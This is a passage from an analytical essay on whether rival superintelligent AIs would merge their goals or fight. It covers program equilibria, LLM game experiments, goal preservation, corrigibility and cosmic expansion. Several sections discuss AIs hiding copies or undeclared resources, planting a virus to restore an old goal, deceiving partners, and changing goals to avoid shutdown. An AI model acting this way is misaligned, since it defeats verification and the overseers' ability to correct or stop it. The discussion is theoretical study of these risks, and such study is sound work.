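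In the equilibrium Dai described, both players submit the same program and transfer their resources. The program cooperates if everyone has done this and cheats otherwise. Suppose players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Two players who merge get 3 each. If B keeps its resources, hoping to get 5, the machine that acts for A cheats, and B gets at most 1. B does no better by submitting a different program, because A's machine cheats in that case too.

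The game has another equilibrium, in which neither player transfers anything and both cheat. So a merger can hold once both sides expect it, but they may never reach it. The game also avoids much of the difficulty by assuming that the machine can always detect whether everyone has transferred, that nobody can hand over 95% of its resources and hide the rest, and that the construction service is trustworthy.

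That last assumption matters most for the final two AIs, for whom Dai could not name a trusted third party in 2008. They would have to run the construction service themselves. Each would need to check what the other contributed to the factory, the materials and the software tools, because a flaw hidden in any of these could change the finished machine.

### Reading each other's code

Game theorists have studied a related arrangement where the players stay separate but their programs can read each other's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, who defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, where no player could do better by submitting a different one.

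The simplest cooperative example for the prisoner's dilemma is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if its opponent's code matches its own character for character, and cheats otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, they cooperate, and neither gains by switching because CliqueBot cheats every other program. But it also cheats a program that does the same thing and differs only in the spelling of one variable name.

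DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation") is more flexible. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Nobody can exploit it, provided that its proof system proves only true statements. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. They relied on Löb's theorem. Roughly, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies.

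Two programs that are willing to cooperate can still fail to do so. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will cheat, while DupocBot cheats unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues showed with a computer-checked proof that when the two meet, CupodBot always cooperates and DupocBot always cheats. Swapping "cooperate" and "cheat" throughout one program turns it into the other, so the two must make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't be the one that gets cheated because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will too. AIs from different galaxies might have programs that are just as badly matched. Joint construction avoids this problem because the AIs end up with one program.

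Dai suggested that agents who know each other's source code can do the same things as agents who agree to merge, and that both need the same technology. Dai's construction game works much like CliqueBot, since the players cooperate only if they have submitted the same program. Freeman's procedure for proving source code already involves most of the work of a merger.

The claim is plausible for a single game in which everyone knows what each player owns. Over a long future, the choice resembles the one between merging and trading. Separate AIs would have to keep checking each other's programs, but they would lose less if a check were wrong.

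Both arrangements fail if one AI can fake what the other sees. Duclaux and colleagues considered players who can always change what their program does without changing what their opponent observes. They proved that transparency then does not change the equilibrium outcomes, as long as players do not choose their programs at random. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players still cheat. Testing has a similar weakness, because an AI that behaves well in every trial situation may behave differently in others.

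They also simulated populations of eight simple programs with partial information about their opponents. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it had met one of the programs it would cooperate with. When the programs required 80% confidence and their information concerned how opponents behave, every population cheated if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, and every population cooperated if it removed 48%. Programs that required 50% confidence needed information that removed only 14% of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. An AI about to hand over everything it owns would probably want near certainty.

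### Experiments with language models

Early attempts to build programs that analyse their opponents went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code before a prisoner's dilemma. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

Language models can understand short programs much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are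 probably out of date.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten runs of ten rounds, and before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to the others. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, as the agents came to rely on how earlier rounds had gone.

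The researchers used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could become established. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, those that only maximised their score took over. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) extended a similar approach to a more complex foraging task.

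Glass tested nine short strategies written in plain English instead of code. Players took turns as a "dictator", who read the other player's strategy and then either shared a sum equally or kept it all. Claude Opus 4.6 decided what each strategy required in all 81 cases, and two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of its decisions. In the three most successful strategies, the dictator's choice depended on how the other player would behave as dictator. "Always share" came eighth and "always take" came last.

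Even so, two of the top three refused to share with each other. One punished players who were generous to exploiters, and the other punished anyone who would take from a player who always shares. The judge also influenced the results. If two players each share only with those who would share with them, both sharing and both taking are equally consistent outcomes, and the judging model chose sharing.

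These experiments provide little evidence about a merger, although Glass presented the game as a model of first contact between species in space. The organisers guaranteed that the program or text on display determined the player's moves, whereas two AIs would have to establish this for themselves. The strategies were also short, the players had only points to lose, and nobody could hide resources or run a second copy.

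### Hidden copies and undeclared resources

Even if the successor has exactly the agreed goal, an AI that appears to have shut down may still be running elsewhere with its old goal, because software is easy to copy. It may also have factories or weapons that it never declared.

How much an AI gains by hiding resources depends on whether the successor finds out. Suppose the AIs have agreed to use 58 of 100 units of matter for paperclips and 42 for thumbtacks, but the paperclip AI hides 10 units, which a leftover copy turns into paperclips. If the successor knows this, and its goal counts all paperclips no matter who made them, it can use 48 of its 90 units for paperclips and 42 for thumbtacks, so the paperclip AI gains nothing. If the successor doesn't know, it uses 58% of its 90 units for paperclips, which brings the total used for paperclips to 62.2 units.

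A hidden copy could also attack during the handover. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the near future, describes a way to discourage this. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence with different goals decide not to fight. Together they design a successor, Consensus-1, and the hardware it will run on, and each country replaces its old AI under international monitoring. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both AIs, so this is a merger in Dai's sense.

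Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the successor to be easy to design once somebody knows how to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. They thought replacing both AIs with it would be harder, because each side has to make sure the other is really carrying out the replacement. But cheating becomes riskier as the replacement proceeds. If one side backs out when it is 30% complete, that side has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as all of its opponent's infrastructure. Hiding data centres is risky too, because most of the cheater's own infrastructure will soon be helping to look for them.

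Suppose the paperclip AI starts with 60% of all military power and the thumbtack AI with 40%. If the paperclip AI backs out after handing over 10% of its forces, it still has the larger force, with 54% of the total, but it is weaker than when it started. If it backs out after handing over 30%, it has 42% and faces 58%. So if it preferred the deal to a war at the start, it has less and less reason to back out as the handover continues.

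This works only if the new machines would fight to protect the agreement. A successor that merely valued both products might let the paperclip AI win, because a war would destroy matter that could be made into either one. Its builders might have to give it an explicit duty to resist.

### Consensus-1 as an enforcer

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, three AIs divide up everything beyond Earth. A Chinese system called Deep-2 gets 50%, its ally Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3, which serves the United States and its allies, gets the other 25%. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but Elara-3 accepts a small share because it is averse to risk and wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause.

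Deep-2 and Agent-4 had previously cooperated without an enforcer because neither could seize power alone. That kind of trust lasts only as long as the two need each other, so it could not support a deal with Elara-3, which might soon become intelligent enough to defeat them both. The three AIs therefore design a powerful new AI, again called Consensus-1, to enforce both the division of space and an arms control treaty between governments. Each original AI keeps its own goal, so the deal is a partition rather than a merger.

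To enforce the deal, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs plan new chips that can run nothing else, and estimate that making enough of them will take nearly a year. Until then, they rely on measures that inspectors can easily confirm. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a new AI. Inspectors from several countries stay at the data centres that remain open. Intelligence agencies look for undeclared computers, which they hope make up less than 5% of the total, and the United States watches for biological weapons.

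Later, tamper-resistant devices that show what each server is doing make it possible to reconnect the chips. The first new chips arrive by spring, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. Even then, the AIs are only fairly certain that they have given it the goal of upholding their deal. The treaty could also have broken down at any time. The scenario's author found it hard to predict whether such a deal would hold, and had it hold largely because that was easier to model. The author added that the interim checks work only because people had invested in the technology beforehand.

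A scenario cannot show that any of this would work, but it gives an idea of how much time it might take and how much computing power might sit unused. The three AIs are all on one planet, where human inspectors can visit the known data centres. The AIs still need about a year, and most of the world's AI computing power is out of use for the first few months.

Gatlen, a critic of the earlier *AI 2027*, doubted that its American and Chinese AIs could have merged. A lead of a few months might make one AI far more intelligent than the other, and the weaker AI then could not tell whether the stronger was deceiving it about the successor. Gatlen compared this to the economists' lemon problem, in which buyers who cannot tell good used cars from bad ones will not pay full price for a good one. The weaker AI might likewise demand better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than the stronger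 AI would accept. It could insist on a successor simple enough for it to understand, but it might still miss a trap that only a more intelligent AI would think of.

Gatlen also expected the checks to take so long that a third AI might overtake both, and doubted that anyone could separate an AI's values from the rest of it. Gatlen considered a lottery instead. Suppose a fight would give the stronger AI a 40% chance of winning and the weaker a 10% chance, and would otherwise destroy both. They could agree to a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting the weaker AI and a 20% chance of deleting the stronger, which would double each one's chance of taking control. But this is much the same as Dai's die, and Gatlen recognised that it has the same flaw, because there is no more powerful third party to carry out the result.

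### Checks across light-years

Two AIs that meet in space could not visit each other's infrastructure so easily. *AI 2027* mentions theoretical reasons to expect no aliens for 50 million light-years beyond the edge of our galaxy. If two AIs started 50 million light-years apart and met halfway, each would have territory stretching back 25 million light-years. An order to hand over the home galaxy would take 25 million years to arrive, and confirmation would take another 25 million. Until then, neither AI could be sure that the other's older colonies had obeyed.

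The same distances would slow down an attack. A fleet hidden in the home galaxy would need more than 25 million years to reach the border, and the successor could use that time to prepare. The more serious risk may be that distant colonies keep making paperclips and never hand anything over.

The AIs could reduce this risk by merging in stages. They could start with the territory near the border, where each can inspect the other's machines, and let the successor take over other regions as its inspectors reach them. An AI that expected such a meeting could also build all its colonies to accept any successor it had properly authorised, and let the other AI examine the colonies near the border. But those colonies would be weak evidence about distant ones, which might have a different design or have changed over millions of years.

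If the AIs could not solve this problem, they might merge only what they could inspect. The successor would then pursue the merged goal in a zone around the border, while each AI continued to pursue its original goal in its older territory.

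## Would an AI that protects its goals agree to change them?

Even a perfect method of checking is useless if neither AI is willing to change its goal, and a well-known theory suggests that neither would be. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that AIs will want to preserve their utility functions, because an AI that wants a high score on its present function does best if it keeps maximising that function. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) described a robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible. It would resist anyone who tried to make it care about checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

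The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent is more likely to achieve its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom considered this even more fundamental than survival for software agents, because they can move to a new machine or copy themselves exactly, and losing one machine hardly matters if a copy goes on pursuing the goal. A merger seems to be the kind of change such an agent would resist, because the merged successor will turn some of its matter into thumbtacks.

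### When a change serves the old goal

The paperclip AI protects its goal only because doing so usually leads to more paperclips. In the earlier example, keeping the goal means a war, which the AI values at 0.48, while it values merging at 0.58. Both values come from its present utility function, so the same reasoning that normally leads it to keep its goal now leads it to accept the change.

Omohundro recognised cases in which an AI would accept a change to its goals. An AI that had become very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. One that had lost a war would rather accept a change that kept some of its original goals than be completely destroyed. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) made the related point that an AI has less motive to fight humanity when it is less likely to win, because its choice depends on how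 the expected utility of fighting compares with that of cooperating.

If the two AIs build a third, as in the first form of merger that Dai described, neither has to edit its own goal. The paperclip AI can keep its goal until it shuts down. But goal-content integrity concerns what future machines will pursue, so the AI still has to make the same comparison.

If acting like a merged AI would produce more paperclips, the paperclip AI could act that way and keep its old goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that the AI may still have reason to change its goal, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. In its example, a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions will shoot unless the victim's function changes, however the victim behaves.

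Miller and colleagues concluded that an AI should change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve the old one better. They thought this would usually happen only if the AI cares how others will treat it and others can at least partly observe its goal. These conditions closely match two requirements for a merger: neither AI can easily conquer the other, and each can check the other's goal.

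Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that when an agent abandons a goal, it never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, because it has not yet failed before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards.

In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and needs two days to do it. She will lose interest unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic thought it would be irrational for her to decide not to press it, because she still has the goal when she decides. Another commenter considered an AI that judges each future moment by the values it will have then. That AI would want to rewrite itself immediately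 to want something easy, so it would have little reason to bargain over galaxies. The paperclip AI judges whole futures by its present goal, so the critic's reply applies to it. It has a reason to protect its goal, and the same reason to compromise on it when that produces more paperclips.

### Changing goals to win trust

Bostrom listed several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might want to become the kind of agent that has certain values, such as compassion. Storing part of its utility function might take more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. It might want to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about its goals. It might also miss out on good deals because potential partners do not trust it to keep its word, in which case it could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Bostrom noted that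 agents that can change their goals flexibly and openly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

Omohundro mentioned a more hostile version, which he credited to Shulman. An AI could add a desire for revenge, even revenge that would set back its other goals, to its utility function and show the change to a possible attacker to deter it.

Neither change is a merger. An AI that has made itself keep its promises could otherwise still want only paperclips, and it could honour a border treaty or a trade contract as reliably as a merger agreement.

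Miller and colleagues explained why a good reputation might not be enough. An AI that could rewrite itself would lose less by cheating, because it could make itself trustworthy again afterwards. Others would therefore trust its record less. If they knew it could make itself honest, they would also take its failure to do so as a sign that it planned to cheat.

But complete honesty has disadvantages. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the surrounding fields. An AI known to be incapable of lying would announce that the castle was strong whenever that was true, so attackers would infer weakness from its silence, and it would lose the castle half the time. An AI known to lie would lose only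 the fields. Two AIs about to negotiate a merger would have a similar reason to bind themselves to the final agreement but not to honesty in general.

The ability to change goals can also prevent a deal. Miller and colleagues considered two agents who must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that had made itself hate any share below $80 would probably get $80, but two such agents would both get nothing. In the war example, the paperclip AI could make itself hate any share below 65%. The thumbtack AI would still do better to accept 35% than to fight for an expected 32%. But if the thumbtack AI had meanwhile made itself hate any share below 45%, the two demands would total 110%, so no division could meet both.

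### Coalitions of AIs, and whether goals depend on intelligence

Miller and colleagues began their paper with a story about a paperclip AI on Earth. Its programmers become afraid of it, so to avoid being switched off, it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Later it gives a third of the weight each to paperclips, its programmers and humanity. It makes these changes because a powerful AI with a mixed goal can produce more paperclips than one that has been switched off.

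The AI then expands through nearby galaxies and meets AIs from alien civilisations, which form coalitions to fight other coalitions. As each AI gets smarter, its partners expect it to find better ways to betray them. Each therefore spends much of its new wealth on changing its utility function to appear trustworthy, whether or not it is. Eventually thousands of rivals are barely surviving, and each keeps only a little of its original goal. But most have also adopted a little of everyone else's, so nearly all care slightly about paperclips and human welfare.

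The last stage of the story requires very harsh conditions. Many AIs with the same technology must be competing for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind must be fatal, and the AIs must fail to coordinate to reduce the competition. Miller and colleagues imagined AIs that meet in random pairs every day and get more resources the more of their utility function they devote to influencing other agents. If many of them are struggling to survive, that part grows until it takes up nearly the whole function. Two AIs that meet at one border face much milder conditions, and merging would be the kind of coordination that keeps competition from becoming so severe.

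Miller and colleagues mainly challenged Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. They accepted a weak version, that almost any such combination can exist in some environment, but rejected the strong version, that almost any combination can exist in every environment. They argued that an AI among powerful rivals would probably change its goal so that they would treat it better, and that a more intelligent AI would be better at working out which changes to make.

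This does little damage to the thesis as Bostrom stated it, because he was describing which minds are possible and already allowed that some might not last. For example, an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The objection is more serious for anyone who uses the thesis to predict what AIs will want after they have met rivals. Even then, the paperclip AI comes to value thumbtacks because agreeing to do so gets it more paperclips, not because it has understood something good about thumbtacks. An AI without rivals would have no such reason to accept anyone else's values. Miller and colleagues stressed that their argument does not weaken the case that AI is dangerous.

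### AIs that could not agree

Some AIs could not accept a merged goal even if it brought them more of almost everything they wanted. An AI with an absolute prohibition, for example, treats a certain outcome as worse than any loss of paperclips. In a weighted sum, that outcome would score minus infinity for any positive weight, so the successor would have to obey the prohibition too. The thumbtack AI might tolerate a ban on destroying one particular planet, but it could not accept a ban on making thumbtacks.

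A prohibition on the AI's own conduct could be an even greater obstacle. An AI that must never help build a thumbtack-making machine would have to refuse the merger, even if refusing led to a war it would probably lose and a universe full of thumbtacks. But a dislike of editing its own code might not stop an AI from merging. Omohundro expected an AI with such a dislike to get around it by building other agents to do what it could not do itself, and Dai's first form of merger is to build another agent.

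An AI might also value its survival as an end in itself. Suppose the paperclip AI gets an extra 0.2 from any future in which it survives with its old goal, and it survives a war only if it wins. The war is then worth 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.60, so the AI would reject a merger that gave it 58% of the matter but accept one that gave it 61%. If survival were worth more than a third to it, the war would be worth more than 0.68, and the thumbtack AI would rather fight than offer that much. With survival worth 0.2, a border that gave the paperclip AI 58% and left it running would be worth 0.58 + 0.2 = 0.78, so it would have a strong reason to prefer partition.

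Rewriting the AI without shutting it down would help only if it valued its machinery or memories. Bostrom pointed out that keeping the same goal may be a key part of survival for software that can easily change bodies. An AI that thought of itself this way would regard the rewriting as its end.

### AIs built to accept correction

An AI that accepts human correction might seem easy to merge with, because it is already willing to have its goal changed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn a goal that does not include its own preservation into one that accepts updates. The paper proves that an AI with the new goal lets people interrupt it and, under a certain condition, otherwise acts as it would have with the old goal. If the people in charge approved a merger, they could send the merged goal as an update.

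In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objected that the successor cannot both remain open to correction and be safe from it. Suppose the thumbtack AI is to get 42% of the matter, but people on the other side will still be able to change the successor's goal after the merger. If they removed thumbtacks from it, the thumbtack AI would get nothing. If it thought the chance of this was above about 24%, the merger would be worth less to it than war, which is worth 0.32.

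If both AIs were correctable but answered to different groups, the successor could require both groups to approve any change. Neither group could then stop the successor alone, though the ability to do so is much of the reason for making an AI correctable. The groups might accept this if they trusted each other, but then they might not need a merger to avoid conflict.

Dai is probably right that an AI cannot remain fully correctable after merging with one that is not correctable. The same problem arises with border treaties and trade contracts, because the correctable AI's humans could order it to break those too. However, only a merger would leave the thumbtack AI unable to retaliate.

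### AIs without an explicit utility function

The discussion so far has assumed that both AIs have utility functions that somebody could write down. A sceptic replied to Dai that an AI might behave as if it had a utility function while its values were stored in a neural network in a form that is hard to express. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that the many values in the human texts from which AIs learn cannot be reduced to a single utility function. On this view, a superintelligence would keep this variety of values because it helps the AI adapt to an unpredictable world.

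The objection also weakens the claim that AIs would protect their goals. According to *Instrumental succession*, that claim assumes an AI already has either some self-interest or a fixed final goal with an explicit utility function. The paper attributes reports of AIs trying to preserve themselves mainly to their imitating human behaviour in their training data. An AI with no definite goal might not resist having its goals changed, but the other AI would have trouble knowing what to put into the merged function for it.

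Omohundro expected the difficulty to be temporary. An AI that plans to improve itself repeatedly needs its later versions to serve its present goals, so it has reason to make those goals clear. It also has reason to remove inconsistencies that others could exploit. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles until it ran out of money. Bostrom was more cautious about the related problem of inconsistent probabilities. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, may lose little by leaving its beliefs slightly incoherent. An AI expecting to bargain with an alien superintelligence would have more reason to make its beliefs coherent.

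Dai replied that he never meant the argument to depend on explicit utility functions. He thought that AIs might only need to isolate the parts of their networks that encode their values. A successor could then maximise a weighted average of those parts' outputs. But the AIs would probably still have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights, because the scale of each network's scores would be arbitrary.

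Even after isolating the right parts, the builders would have to specify what the successor should do with them. Omohundro warned that a chess robot told to maximise the number in its win counter could increase the number without playing chess. A successor told to maximise the output of two networks might tamper with the networks. The builders would have to make it use the unaltered networks to score predicted futures, and hope that the scores were sensible for futures unlike any the networks had scored before.

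Dai also suggested that the AIs could negotiate over a successor with compromise values, without first writing down their own. The nearest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together. The AIs could compare proposed designs by predicting how each would behave, and choose one that both preferred to war. This requires no formula, but an AI that cannot state what it values may find it hard to tell whether a design will still serve those values in a billion years.

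In his last reply, Dai argued that if some minds have values too entangled to separate, others nearly as intelligent will not, and the ability to merge will help them outcompete the rest. That may be true in a long contest among many AIs, but it is less useful for predicting a first meeting between two AIs that may each have developed without a rival. Dai also expected AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, to merge more easily, which he thought was bad news for humans. Human values are harder to write down, so an AI that held them might be at a disadvantage in such negotiations.

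### What would keep the merged goal in place?

Once the merger is complete, goal-content integrity helps preserve it. A successor that values both products will resist attempts to make it value only one, for the same reason that the original AIs protected their own goals. But it will judge any later change by the merged function, so it could accept a change that is terrible for one of the originals.

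Miller and colleagues illustrated this with a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that adopt a shared goal, which weights both products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose a war would leave them with an expected 30 units of each product, while joining the third AI would produce 100 units of thumbtacks and no paperclips. Under their shared goal, fighting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 30 and joining is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so they join. The AI that originally wanted only paperclips now tries to get rid of them, even though it agreed to every change to its goal.

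To prevent this, the paperclip AI could insist from the start on a clause that forbids any later change that would be a loss under its original utility function. The clause would block the third AI's demand, which would reduce the expected number of paperclips from 30 to 0. The thumbtack AI might object, since the clause would leave it 70 units of thumbtacks worse off in this case. But it would want the same protection against an AI that hated thumbtacks, so before either threat appeared, both might agree to a clause that protected both original goals.

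Such a clause has to be narrow. Miller and colleagues pointed out that partners will trust an AI less if its old goal makes the new one easier to erase. A clause that only blocks further changes avoids this problem, but one that lets the paperclip AI restore its old goal would defeat the purpose of merging. Even a narrow clause, if badly worded, could prevent a useful agreement with a third party.

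Before adopting the merged goal, an AI could also hide a virus that would later restore its old one. Its new self would not want this, so it would have to search for anything its old self had left behind. In Miller and colleagues' story, the paperclip AI considers destroying itself to rule out a return to its former goal, but decides that the risk is too small. Hiding such a virus is harder when the two AIs build a new AI together than when they rewrite an existing one. Any searching that remains uses up part of the 20% of the matter that the two AIs saved by not fighting.

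## Would two expanding AIs be evenly matched when they met?

An AI that could conquer its neighbour cheaply would have little reason to share the universe with it. Alexander avoided this problem by choosing odds of 60 to 40, which describe two AIs of similar strength. With more lopsided odds, the weaker AI could still bargain for something, but its share would fall with its chance of winning and with the damage a war would do. Under Nash's rule, the weaker AI gets its chance of winning multiplied by whatever would survive the war, plus half of whatever the war would destroy:

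| Weaker AI's chance of winning | Its share if war destroys 1% | If war destroys 20% | If war destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 42% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 11% | 25.5% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% | 25% |

The weaker AI's share falls smoothly with its chance of winning, so there are no particular odds at which the stronger AI would stop offering anything. But a deal can benefit both AIs only if making it uses up less than a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 1% of the matter and checking the successor would use up 2%, no division can leave both better off than fighting, even if they are evenly matched. So a war that would destroy little is a bigger obstacle to a merger than long odds are.

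A small difference in strength might also make a large difference to the odds. Conflict researchers use contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's resources into its chance of winning. With a gradual formula, an AI with three times its rival's forces might have a 75% chance of winning. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein used an all-or-nothing formula to study whether the first powerful AI on Earth could disable all later ones. In their model, the first AI wins if its attack is ready before the second AI's defence. Suppose the first AI starts on day 0, and an attack takes 30 days to prepare and carry out, while a defence takes 3. If the second AI starts on day 15, its defence is ready on day 18 and it survives. If it starts on day 28, its defence isn't ready until day 31 and it loses everything.

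If the AIs start in different galaxies, the attacker may have to travel for millions of years. That would give a younger AI much longer to prepare, and it might even catch up with the older one's technology before they met.

### The limits of technology

The physicist Max Tegmark gave the main argument for parity in *Our Next Billion Years*, an excerpt from his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Europeans could conquer Africa and the Americas because they had better technology, but two superintelligent civilisations would probably reach the same technological plateau long before they met, because the laws of physics limit both equally. Tegmark thought it unlikely that either could then easily conquer the other.

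Tegmark's energy figures show how much a plateau would matter. Today's nuclear reactors turn about 0.08% of their uranium's mass into energy, while a power plant around a fast-spinning black hole could convert 42% of the matter that fell in. An AI with a black hole plant would get about 500 times as much energy from the same matter as an AI with only today's reactors. Once both had black hole plants, later inventions could increase their yield by a factor of at most about 2.4, because nothing can convert more than 100%. Computing also has a limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, which Tegmark put at 36 orders of magnitude above an ordinary laptop.

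This is a good reason to expect similar technology, provided that both AIs have had enough time and neither has made a surprising discovery in physics that the other has missed. It is a weaker reason to expect similar strength, because two AIs with identical weapons designs could own very different amounts of matter, and one might have devoted far more resources to defence.

### When would they meet?

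The best-known estimate of when expanding civilisations would meet comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They modelled what they called "grabby" civilisations, which could include AIs. In the model, these civilisations:

- expand in every direction at one common speed
- visibly change the regions they control
- appear at random places, more and more often as the universe ages, but never inside a region that another already controls
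- last until another grabby civilisation displaces them.

The timing comes from the idea that life has to pass several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of passing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. If *n* is 6, a place with twice as much time has 64 times the chance. Some stars will last about two thousand times longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear far in the future, and humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explained this by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any species that evolves outside one has to do so before then.

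The model has three unknowns. Hanson and colleagues estimated the power from the history of life on Earth, with a middle estimate of 6. They set the birth rate by assuming that humanity's date is typical of when grabby civilisations begin. They inferred that the expansion speed is more than half that of light because we see no such civilisations. We would probably see some if they expanded slowly, whereas one expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does. They concluded that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

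For a merger, the useful figure is how long a civilisation has between its own start and its first meeting. Hanson and colleagues gave numbers for two scenarios:

| | Half the speed of light, power of 6 | Three-quarters of the speed of light, power of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% meet a neighbour within | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% meet one within | 488 million years | 188 million years |
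| 75% meet one within | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

If an AI needs less than a few million years to reach the limits of technology, almost every AI in these scenarios would get there before it met anyone. The model supports Tegmark's argument, but the only technology it includes is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues assumed to be the same for all. They defended this assumption by citing competitive pressure to expand faster and the uniformity of space on large scales.

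*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) notes a tension between the model and the cosmological principle, the assumption that no region of the universe is special, because humans would have to live in one of the places that expansion had not yet reached. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that machines might expand without being easy to see. An empty sky would then be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues had accepted part of this point, writing that current data cannot determine the speed if the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed.

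*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) argues for simpler models of expansion, because critics can use one doubtful assumption to dismiss a whole theory. It suggests that this has reduced the impact of the grabby aliens idea. Hanson and colleagues warned that their results are less reliable if humanity is among the first civilisations to appear. The dates in the table are therefore rough, but the argument for equal technology would hold even if they were badly wrong, because it requires only a gap of some millions of years between an AI's start and its first meeting.

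The model by Hanson and colleagues leaves open whether civilisations fight or keep peaceful borders when they meet. Only the calculation of final sizes assumes that each civilisation keeps its territory. Under that assumption, the civilisations that start earliest tend to end up largest.

### Head starts and territory

How much larger an older neighbour might be depends on geometry, which Olson (2016) worked out for two civilisations in *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*. Olson partly had superintelligent AIs in mind, since an AI with almost any goal may want more resources. In this model, both civilisations expand at the same speed, and whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. The border between them is flat if they start at the same time, but it curves around the younger one if the other started earlier.

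Suppose the paperclip AI starts first, 3 billion light-years from the thumbtack AI's home, and both expand at half the speed of light. The thumbtack AI sets out just as the first light from the paperclip AI's expansion arrives. By then, the paperclip AI has covered half the distance, or 1.5 billion light-years. The two close the remaining gap together, each covering 0.75 billion light-years. They meet when the paperclip AI's territory has a radius of 2.25 billion light-years and the thumbtack AI's a radius of 0.75 billion. The paperclip AI has three times the radius and so 27 times the volume. (Distances here are on a map that expands along with the universe.)

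Halving the head start would reduce the ratio to about 4.6. The ratio can't exceed 27 at this speed if the younger AI sees no neighbour before it sets out, because with a longer head start, light from the older AI would reach it before then. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, the limit is nearly 7,000.

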